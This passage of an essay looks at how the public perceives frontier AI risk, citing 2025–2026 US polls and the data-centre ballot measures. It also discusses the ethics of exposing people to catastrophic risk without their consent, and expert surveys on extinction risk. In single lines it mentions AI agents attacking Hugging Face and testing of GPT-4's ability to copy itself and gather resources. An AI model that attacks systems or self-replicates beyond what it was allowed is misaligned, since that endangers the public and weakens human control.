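- **Unknown.** A hazard scores high if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects.

Nuclear power scored high on both factors, especially dread. Bicycles scored low on both, although cycling kills people every year. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. The other factor was a weaker predictor of what people wanted done.

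### Choice or catastrophe?

Involuntariness is one of the characteristics of a risk that correlate with dread. The risks people choose, such as skiing or smoking, mostly kill one person at a time and leave that person some control, while the risks imposed on them, such as a reactor or a dam, can kill thousands who can do nothing about it. If people object more to nuclear power than to skiing, we can't tell from that alone which difference they object to. In *Facts and Fears*, Slovic and his colleagues suggested that much of the apparent aversion to involuntary risk is an aversion to other unpleasant features that tend to come with it, especially the potential for catastrophe and the unfair distribution.

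Starr measured risk in deaths per person-hour, which doesn't distinguish deaths that happen separately from deaths that happen together. Suppose a million people each run a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying in an hour, and another million run a one-in-a-million chance of all dying together in that hour. Both cases have one expected death per million person-hours, so they appear at the same height on his graph. Most people would not think them equally bad, and an analyst using this measure may attribute the difference in their reactions to something else, such as whether the activity was voluntary.

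To separate the effects of choice and catastrophe properly, researchers would need risks that are involuntary but undramatic and risks that are voluntary but catastrophic. Involuntary, undramatic risks are easy to find, such as the risk to pedestrians from careless drivers, which few people worry much about. Voluntary catastrophic risks hardly exist, because a disaster that kills thousands is voluntary only if all of them chose the risk. The psychometric studies therefore give good reason to doubt that choice explains the whole gap Starr found, but they can't show how much of it choice does explain.

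Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the psychology, sociology and political science of the subject in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, and doubted that anyone could identify a threshold of risk that society as a whole finds acceptable. Someone who knew every statistic about reactors could still want to avoid deaths that come all at once, or that fall on people who gain nothing. That preference isn't a factual mistake, so the old complaint that dread is simply ignorance of the technical facts is only sometimes true.

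### Where AI falls on the map

Slovic's map is older than frontier AI, so we have to infer AI's place on it from AI's features. AI would probably score high on most of the features that make up dread. The developers themselves warn of losing control, the worst outcomes could reach everyone at once, and the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought the public was highly vulnerable to the risks but much less responsible for dealing with them. AI would also score high on the unknown factor. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why [the models are] doing what they're doing".

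A chatbot on somebody's phone is a familiar hazard that its owner chose and can stop by closing the app. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use one every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Many of the same people must therefore be relaxed about AI as a tool but wary of it once it has power over them, which is what one would expect from the research on control.

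The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity makes people calmer about AI, as the psychometric account implies it should. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds more optimism among the heaviest users. But Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that the share of voters under 30 who were very or extremely worried about AI rose by 13 points in the two years to December 2025, compared with seven points among voters overall. Voters under 30 were also three times as likely as those 65 and over to use AI every month. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI, which had improved for two years in its survey with Bentley University, became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults.

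The argument about imposed risk should therefore not rely on Starr's factor of 1,000. A critic cannot set a limit for OpenAI by dividing the risk that skiers accept by that factor. Nor can a developer justify a larger risk by claiming that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit. Public hostility to frontier AI would also not by itself show that people object to the lack of choice, since the catastrophic potential and the lack of control would be enough to produce it.

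Dread is a poor guide to how likely a disaster is. The public, for example, ranked nuclear power as far riskier than experts did. That episode is a weak reason to discount public fear of AI, because many of the people who build frontier AI are alarmed themselves, as their July letter showed.

### What Americans say about the pace of AI

Most recent polls ask about AI in general, and the most common question is about speed. Pew, AP-NORC and YouGov all found majorities who think AI is moving too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and speed:

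| Poll | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, to manage risks to the US: 8 in 10. Rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China: 2 in 10 |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Too quickly 63%, about the right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | US adults | Too fast 71% |
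| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The similar Pew and AP-NORC figures don't prove that opinion held steady between February and September, through a summer in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for practically everyone. Among the people who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said "too quickly". Opinion may have softened, or AP-NORC may have nudged undecided people towards "about right", but we can't tell which from these two polls.

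People were worried about AI well before this year's incidents. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, while 86% believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. That 86% could include people who put the chance at one in a million, because they only had to believe that a catastrophe was possible.

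AP-NORC also asked what the government should treat as important. About eight in ten respondents said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Roughly three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast" when asked about speed.

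In a March NBC News poll, 57% of registered voters said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and 34% said the opposite (Smith 2026, *Poll*). When the Foundation for American Innovation asked voters whether AI would be more helpful or more harmful in the future, the split was much more even, with 42% expecting it to be more helpful and 39% more harmful. The word "risks" may prompt people to think of the worst that might happen, while "helpful" may remind them of everyday uses, such as fixing a spreadsheet with a chatbot.

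People also distrust the companies' motives, but don't think they are all bad. In a CBS News (2026) poll of American adults on 13–15 May, 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 78% thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. These answers suggest that many people expect AI to bring benefits but expect somebody else to get a large part of them, and unfair distribution is part of Slovic's dread factor.

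Nearly all of this evidence comes from one country, but most of the people exposed to the risk live elsewhere. A KPMG study of 17 countries, which Axios cited in 2023, found that 71% of people thought AI regulation was necessary. In China, 86% were confident that their government could regulate it, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. Those figures are nearly four years old and date from just after ChatGPT appeared.

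### The vote against data centres

In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in 13 states decided on 41 local and state measures to restrict data centres and passed 40 of them, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Eleven municipalities in Ohio banned new data centres. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% a major factor, while 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

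It is less clear what "the issue" was, because the sources describe it differently. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the combined 56% as voters moved by data centres. Truthout calls the issue "data centers and AI", and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) refers to "AI and data centers". If the question joined the two, the answers don't distinguish voters angry about their electricity bills from voters afraid of extinction.

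People give mostly local reasons for opposing data centres. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked respondents to explain this opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry, a category that includes far more than fear of catastrophe.

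The share of Americans who are extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment has also grown, from 41% to 53% in a year, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). A Blue Rose Research poll in December 2025 found that Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant than a data centre. This would have surprised Slovic's respondents, who dreaded nuclear power, but it probably has more to do with data centres' noise and water use than with dread.

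Some people seem to want AI development to continue without wanting a data centre near their home. In a CNBC poll reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), about 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement want companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, and 27% favour a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home.

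Still, worries about data centres overlap with worries about AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters in the network's exit poll saw AI as doing more harm than good. These voters opposed local data centres, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to them. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since the hum of a nearby data centre may turn someone against AI in general.

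### What the answers leave open

Percentages don't measure how strongly people hold a view. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people about 39 political issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. AI clearly mattered more to voters by November, but Nazzaro and Frazin still put the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy at the top of voters' concerns.

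Few of the questions make people give something up. Fox News came closest by asking people to choose between caution and racing China, and far more chose caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, shows why one such answer is not enough. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. But most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too, and the survey does not show which goal people would give up if China didn't.

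Fear of catastrophe may also matter less to the public than the argument about imposed risk suggests. When the Foundation for American Innovation asked voters whether they worried more about economic disruption or about AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards economic disruption. People who say AI is moving too fast may therefore be worried about their jobs.

None of these questions was about whether people would accept the same risk if they had chosen it, so none of them tests Starr's claim. Whether an election or a poll could amount to consent is a separate matter. The ballot measures did at least let some voters refuse new data centres, and in Alhambra, California, 82% voted to ban them. Although the ban will spare residents the noise, a model trained in another state could still harm them.

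## Is it wrong to expose people to a risk they have not agreed to?

The passengers in Häggström's taxi are in a better position than the voters of Alhambra, because the driver asks them before he tries to jump the opening bridge, and they can stop him by refusing. Häggström notes that they also know the odds, which nobody does for an AI release, and that they have far less to gain or lose.

Häggström treats the missing odds as a reason for more caution. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), gives an example that helps explain why. A man checks a revolver carefully and says he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, because how sure he needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Hansson adds that for a layperson, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest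 part of a technology's risk. Ignorance doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, and the unknown probability could be far below 1%, but a developer who doesn't know it can't offer anyone the driver's bargain.

The taxi case has a weakness as an argument about consent, because the jump would be foolish even for a driver alone in his car. If everyone in the car has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens each person's life by about five months on average, and the jump saves only five minutes. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. The jump might now be worth the risk to her, but if she can answer, the driver should still ask her. Her two healthy relatives would run the same risk for no medical benefit of their own. This version is closer to frontier AI, where the benefits may be large but would be shared unevenly.

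### Forbid everything or allow anything

Every plane that flies over a city has a tiny chance of crashing into a house. If the people below have a right not to be put at any risk, nobody may fly over them, or even drive past them, unless they all agree. If they have no such right, an airline may do anything whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms, even if the passengers get all the benefits and the people below suffer all the harms. Hansson looks for a position in between. He starts by presuming that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override it.

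The main answers are easier to compare using one example. Suppose an AI release has one chance in 1,000 of killing all eight billion people now alive, and if it doesn't, it will help doctors prevent one death in seven. The figures for the risk and the benefit are invented.

### Adding up the expected deaths

The simplest method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The imaginary release would cause eight million expected deaths. About 60 million people die every year, and the release would prevent more than eight million of those deaths in its first year. The developer should therefore go ahead under this method, if we leave out future generations.

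Hansson explains the usual argument for this method with seat belts. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 without, compulsory belts will save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over thousands of accidents. The argument is much weaker for rare events. Hansson compares a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 50 people with a one-in-ten chance of killing one. The first has half the expected deaths, but nobody can tell which will kill fewer people on a single occasion. A regulator who applies the same rule to many decisions can rely on averages again, but not for a disaster such as a nuclear war, which is too large to even out. Hansson's point removes the most intuitive argument for expected value in the case of human extinction. It doesn't refute the method, because its defenders also argue from the consistency of a person's choices, which doesn't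 depend on averages over many cases.

Expected value also ignores who gets hurt. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Expected value requires sending the repairman, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending him would be unfair and would infringe his rights. *Risk Ethics* adds that the method makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk yourself for some gain and imposing the same risk on somebody else for the same gain.

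These objections are weaker against the imaginary release than against a factory that pollutes one town, because the release would endanger everybody and might benefit most people. They would be stronger if the most likely disaster were a cyberattack on hospitals in a country that had gained little from AI.

Hansson rejects the alternative of judging a decision by what actually happens, because it is useless to someone who has to decide beforehand. He describes an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced before a very heavy load crosses it. The bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing, but it holds. If only results counted, she did the right thing, and so did OpenAI in releasing GPT-5, however large the risk was at the time.

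### A right against risk

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. The stranger wakes up unhurt, but most people would say the man wronged him. This judgment is the main reason to think people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished a right against any risk of harm from a narrower right against high risks, and David McCarthy defended the broader right.

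The wider right would again ground the planes. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid this. The first is a threshold, so that only risks above a certain probability violate the right, but it is hard to decide where to set it. As Hansson reports, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick noticed in 1974 that traditional theories of rights have no minimum for certain harms, since stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. These theories therefore offer no principle for choosing a minimum probability. The second is to let people infringe the right if they compensate those they expose. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right without an adequate account of the threshold.

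We may not need an exact threshold to judge the imaginary release. A single driver adds far less than one chance in a million to any particular stranger's risk of dying this year. A threshold just high enough to allow driving would be far too low to allow a one-in-1,000 chance of death. But a threshold based only on probability leaves out the lives the model would save, and someone with a fatal illness could fairly object to that.

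Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to avoid prohibiting almost all action by also counting the rights of those who impose risks. A ban on driving, for example, would take something important from drivers. This argument is much weaker for frontier AI, because it is hard to see how training one particular model could matter to a company in the way that moving about matters to a person. Users may have a better claim if they depend on what the model can do.

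A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of a person's right should vary with their attitude to risk, because that attitude indicates how much they value what the right protects. This seems workable between two neighbours, but a frontier developer would have to satisfy eight billion people at once, including very cautious ones.

### Prohibit, or allow and pay

Nozick considered letting people cross each other's boundaries as long as they paid full compensation afterwards. He objected that people would live in fear of some injuries even if they knew they would be compensated. A society may therefore prohibit some dangerous acts outright. But a prohibition also disadvantages the people it restricts. Nozick's example was a man with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. He may never have hit anyone, so those who gain the extra safety should compensate him, for instance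 by paying for his taxis.

Nozick limited the duty to compensate people for forbidding a risky activity to activities that most people do and that play an important part in their lives. He meant it to cover a driver with epilepsy, but not someone who plays Russian roulette on other people. Stuart Russell has compared frontier developers to players of that game, and if the comparison holds, then on Nozick's account the public would owe a developer nothing for forbidding a release. Training frontier models, which five American companies do, is also not an activity that most people do. But most people now use AI, so the public might owe compensation to patients who lost a treatment because of the ban.

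Compensating people afterwards is impossible in the worst case, since extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. A developer could in principle pay everyone in advance, but if each person wanted $10,000 to accept the one-in-1,000 chance, the total would be $80 trillion, nearly 1,000 times what Anthropic raised in its record stock market listing. The model's benefits could count as compensation, but only if each person exposed to the risk receives enough of them.

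### Justifying the risk to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory called contractualism around this kind of justification. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that, under this theory, an act is right if one can justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare people's objections one by one rather than adding them together, so a million headaches can't outweigh one death. They disagree about whether an objection to a risk should depend on a person's chances beforehand (ex ante) or on what happens to somebody in the end (ex post).

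A simplified version of the vaccination cases discussed by Johann Frick shows the difference between judging a risk by people's prospects and judging it by outcomes. A million children will die of a disease unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other causes no limp but has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing for each child, so about 1,000 will die. Beforehand, many parents would choose the riskier vaccine for their own child. Afterwards, about 1,000 children have died so that the others could avoid a limp, and each of them has a much stronger objection than any child with a limp would have had. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes. Frick and Rahul Kumar are usually counted among those who judge by prospects.

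Judging a risk by its outcomes and judging it by each person's prospects both have awkward results. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) warns that judging by outcomes makes most public policy difficult to justify, because a new road or a vaccination campaign will kill someone. Judging by prospects makes the permissibility of a policy depend on whether anyone knows who the victims will be. A vaccination programme that was otherwise permissible could become wrong if a register listed the 1,000 children for whom the vaccine would fail, although the same children would die with or without the register. Judging by prospects might also allow a lottery that sent a few people to fatal medical experiments, if the knowledge gained improved everyone's chances as assessed before the draw.

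The government can be practically certain that some children will die from the vaccine, whereas the imaginary release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everybody and otherwise kills nobody. A critic of the release therefore can't point to a victim who is certain to exist, as a critic of the vaccine can. But if the disaster happened, eight billion people would have the most serious possible objection to the release.

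If the developer judges the risk by each person's prospects, it has to consider people separately. If it goes ahead, a healthy ten-year-old girl faces a one-in-1,000 chance of death for a benefit that may be decades away. If it waits, a man with a month to live may lose his only chance of survival. If contractualists compare these two objections alone, his is stronger, however many other healthy children face the same risk as the girl. That is an odd result for a theory that critics of risky technology often find attractive. The developer would still have to show that the model could save him within the month.

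*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount an objection to a risk according to the objective chance of harm, not our ignorance of whether harm will occur. A coin that hasn't been tossed has a real chance of landing heads, but once it has landed under someone's hand, the 50% reflects only our ignorance. A finished AI model may be more like the covered coin, since its training may already have settled whether it would harm people. If so, an estimated risk of one in 1,000 hardly weakens the objection of people exposed to a dangerous model. But nobody knows beforehand which models are dangerous, so on this view a developer may be unable to tell whether a release is permissible.

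*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging a risk by people's prospects beforehand also can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices are owed reasonable compensation. On this view, if a risk was in everyone's interest beforehand, the people it harms have no complaint, yet most people think a pedestrian hit by a car deserves compensation. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. That would give weight to years spent under a threat of catastrophe even if the catastrophe never came.

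In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) makes the broader objection that many contractualist principles in effect add up harms and benefits across people. She argues that the others work only in a few unusual cases and would rule out all action if extended to ordinary risky conduct. The imaginary release partly supports her view. If everyone faced the same danger and received the same benefit, improving each person's prospects would be the same as reducing expected deaths. The theories lead to different conclusions only when some people gain much less than others.

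### A fair exchange

Hansson's own answer puts that inequality at the centre. He reaches it by trying out five rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before:

1. *A greater benefit must outweigh the risk.* This lets a factory endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers far away.
2. *The benefit must go to the person exposed.* This would end all car traffic, because a stranger's journey is of no use to the pedestrian he might hit.
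3. *People may also share a risk if each gains from the arrangement.* Drivers can now endanger one another, but nobody can trade one sort of risk for another.
4. *The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage.* Someone can now live near one factory and use the products of another. But the rule also allows a society in which workers do all the dangerous jobs and are only slightly better off than they would be on their own.
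5. *That system must also be fair.*

Under the final rule, a developer has to justify exposing each particular person to the risk, not just show that the total benefits exceed the total harms. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would run the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco, but would get a much smaller part of the profits and perhaps a later and smaller part of the medical benefit. Drivers impose similar risks on each other, but she imposes no comparable risk on the shareholder. The exchange therefore looks unfair. The developer can reply that vaccines and mobile phones eventually reached people who had no part in inventing them. If the new treatments reached her village too, the exchange would be fairer, but that depends on prices and public health systems as well as on the model.

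Hansson's rule has a practical advantage for frontier AI, because it applies to the whole system and not to one release at a time. Häggström warns that a risk which seems tolerable once will accumulate if GPT-6, GPT-7 and their rivals all carry it. At 2% for each release, human beings would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. (The highest extinction risk that a person would accept for the sake of AI is sometimes called a "Faust parameter".)

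A developer may also claim to reduce other risks, for example by helping to prevent pandemics. Barry and Cullity's *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022) argues that people can sometimes, but not always, make a risky act permissible by pairing it with one that lowers risk by the same amount. The case for offsetting seems stronger when the same people face the danger and receive the protection, as they would here, than when a company endangers one country and protects another.

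The main difficulty with Hansson's rule is the word "fair". Hardly any existing society shares its risks and benefits fairly, so a strict reading would forbid most of what people do, and Fried's complaint would apply again. A loose reading would permit almost anything. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and admits that it needs to be more specific.

### Where the theories agree

Suppose the developer could halve the risk of the imaginary release with better security and monitoring by giving up some profit, without delaying any treatment. Skipping the precaution would add four million expected deaths. It would infringe the rights of the people exposed, for a purpose they do not share. No one could justify it to them individually, and the extra risk would not help make the exchange work to their advantage. So under each theory, it would be wrong for a developer to skip a precaution whose cost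 would fall mainly on itself.

These moral theories disagree much more when making AI safer means delaying its benefits. Someone who counts expected deaths will weigh the patients who die waiting for a cure against the lives that further testing might save. A believer in strong rights may think the patients have no claim to a cure obtained by endangering everyone else. A contractualist may side with the patient who has a month to live.

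People who weigh expected value and defenders of rights also disagree about the common excuse that somebody else will build the technology anyway. Häggström answers that explaining what people do does not automatically excuse it. In terms of expected value, it can be a partial excuse, because a release adds less risk if a rival would have made a similar one a month later. Most defenders of rights consider it no better than a burglar's excuse that there are other burglars in the street.

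### Consent as a veto

Consent could avoid much of this disagreement, since people can usually permit others to do things to them that would otherwise be wrong. Häggström looks for guidance in geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for example by spraying sulphate particles to reflect sunlight. He thinks it may be the closest comparison for AI that exceeds human ability, because it could affect practically everyone. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2016) distinguishes between consent that might make a risk justifiable to the person who bears it and consent that might make a public decision legitimate. Wong concentrates on legitimacy and compares explicit, implied and hypothetical consent.

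Doctors need explicit consent from their patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this lets one non-expert patient veto some treatments, even against the will of many expert physicians. The veto is reasonable because a refusal usually affects only that patient, and the doctor can still treat everyone else. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology.

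In a later paper, Hansson gave several reasons why informed consent doesn't carry over to engineering projects. Engineers can't identify everyone affected precisely enough, and giving each of them a veto isn't realistic. Informed consent also means accepting or refusing a finished proposal, when the public should help work out the alternatives too.

Identifying who is at risk is easy for extinction, which threatens everybody, but remains difficult for smaller disasters. The difficulty with vetoes is at its worst here, because one refusal among eight billion would stop the release, while a patient who wanted the cure could not veto the delay. Hansson's complaint about finished proposals is perhaps the most useful for AI, because people who could only accept or reject GPT-5 would have no say in whether OpenAI should have built something narrower, such as a model for medical research.

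Even a developer that asked everyone for consent would struggle to inform them about the risk. Wong asks two questions about geoengineering that also apply to frontier AI: how people can give valid consent when scientists themselves are deeply uncertain, and how their consent can be voluntary when nobody can opt out.

### Consent by use, and consent that nobody gave

Developers might say that people accept the risk by using the product. Wong calls this implied consent, meaning consent inferred from people's behaviour in a similar enough situation. Chauncey Starr tried to infer it from accident statistics. Wong objects that the method needs an objective measure of risk to decide which situations are similar, and that people may not apply the values they have as shoppers to other parts of life. The method also gives power to the experts who do the inferring, because they can announce what the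 public has accepted without asking anyone.

Someone who pays for ChatGPT has agreed to a price and some terms of service. Since cancelling would not protect her from a catastrophe, her decision to keep subscribing is little evidence that she accepts that risk. In the 18th century, David Hume objected on similar grounds to the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

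Hypothetical consent depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for instance if they were fully rational and did not know their own place in society. Bostrom makes this kind of argument when he compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation and tries to show that a sensible person would accept the gamble. But surgeons rely on what a patient would have wanted only when the patient can't answer. The public can, and the polls on the speed of AI suggest that many people would disagree with Bostrom.

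It is also unclear what rational people would agree to. Hansson points out that the long debate over John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) produced no single rule for choices under risk that everyone in such an imaginary meeting would follow. Rawls thought the participants would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average outcome. Harsanyi's participants might well approve the imaginary release. Those who followed Rawls's rule would probably reject it, if they thought extinction worse than anything that could happen without the model. In either case the rule for handling risk determines the answer, and the imagined agreement adds little. A further problem, according to Wong, is that geoengineering could change the conditions of human life so much that people would need to agree on what a good life is. The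 same seems true of an AI that ended ageing or most paid work.

### Putting it to a vote

Häggström accepts that individual consent can't work at this scale, but he thinks developers still need democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. He expects the companies' plans, even if they succeed, to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it unjust to do this to people without their agreement.

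He saw no such elections when he wrote in August 2025. The American midterms of November 2026 came a little closer because AI was an issue, but many voters were thinking about local data centres.

A majority vote is less demanding than a veto because it binds those who lose. This is often a reason to distrust votes about risk, as when a city votes to put its waste incinerator in the one district that opposed it. The majority would face the same danger from extinction as the minority, so it is less tempted to be careless with other people's lives. It could still be careless about a smaller disaster likely to harm others. Wong also mentions the view that consent can't normally justify some things, such as slavery, and one might include a large enough risk of extinction among them.

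Developers release models too often for a national vote on each one. Anthropic alone released three in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. More plausibly, voters would choose representatives, who would set up an authority to make the decisions. Wong describes a proposal of this sort for geoengineering by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, in which a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. People who believe that citizens should take part directly in important decisions may find this too weak. Wong replies that they are relying on one disputed ideal of democracy, and should defend it before calling every other arrangement illegitimate.

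### Voters in one country

The United States has about 4% of the world's people. Even a unanimous American referendum in favour of the imaginary release would leave out about 96% of the people the release could kill, as well as anyone not yet born.

Writers on geoengineering have discussed the same problem for years. Lin (2012), in *Geoengineering's Thermostat Dilemma*, asks who should control the planet's temperature, including which nations should decide and what role scientists should have. *The Dark Sun Network* points out that one country's attempt to cool itself could have devastating effects elsewhere. It proposes a network of institutions built from the bottom up, on the principle that no country should dominate another. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* explains that no international body currently has the authority to approve or prevent solar geoengineering. A 1977 treaty forbids only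 hostile changes to the environment, and even a Swiss proposal for a United Nations expert group failed in 2024.

Some writers conclude that if the world can't govern a technology fairly, nobody should use it. *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreements on Solar Geoengineering* starts from this position and looks for ways to prevent planetary-scale use. Applied to AI, it would mean no more dangerous releases until an institution existed in which Malawi had a real voice, which could take decades. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, take the opposite side and argue that consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden. They are writing about a climate crisis that is already getting worse, so a frontier developer who wanted to borrow their argument would need a comparable emergency. Bostrom would offer death from old age, and others might offer the danger that a rival country develops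 the technology first. Old age is deadly but isn't getting worse, which makes it harder to argue that there is no time to seek consent.

An American vote would have some value even though asking the whole world may be impossible for now. It would give a say to some of the people exposed to the risk, and the leading companies are under American law. But it would not mean that everyone else had consented.

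### No one voted on the car

Defenders of the developers can reply that no country held a referendum before people began to use electricity, cars or the internet, and that most people are glad to have them.

The precedent of cars is a good defence of AI's ordinary risks, but not of its catastrophic ones. Cars spread over decades, and voters who disliked the number of deaths could elect governments that brought in driving tests, speed limits and seat belts. Their consent came late and was never unanimous, but they had a chance to refuse or ask for changes, which nobody would have after human extinction.

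Häggström notes that the closest precedent for risking everyone's life at once is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, could not rule out that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. Häggström sees an eerie similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but called for more research. OpenAI released the model too. The nuclear test at least had an elected government in charge of it, unlike GPT-4, although that government had told the voters nothing.

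## How large is the risk, and who can say?

In 1945, physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they knew roughly how nuclei react and how quickly hot gas loses energy. Other physicists could check their work. Nobody has equations like that for frontier AI, so anyone estimating its risk has to rely on what experts think, how models behave in tests, and what has already gone wrong.

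### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors received responses from 2,778 people who had published in the field's leading venues. They asked how good or bad it would be for humanity if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. When asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording, according to IFLScience.

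Researchers answered the next survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian news site, gives the new figures for extinction or a similar loss of power:

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 41–51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings combined |

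The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, which suggests that researchers had not become far more worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In the later survey, 49% of respondents gave an answer below 10%, so the median only just reached that figure.

The answers also varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He says that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that this field can't agree on anything. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines about the 2023 survey hid the disagreement by announcing that researchers saw a 5% chance of the end of humanity.

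The wording of a question can change survey answers substantially. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The questions differ slightly, but the surveyors could not fully explain the 56-year gap. In the previous survey, the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Researchers' estimates of the chance that such machines will kill everyone are probably no more precise than their estimates of when the machines will arrive.

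### Who answers, and who doesn't

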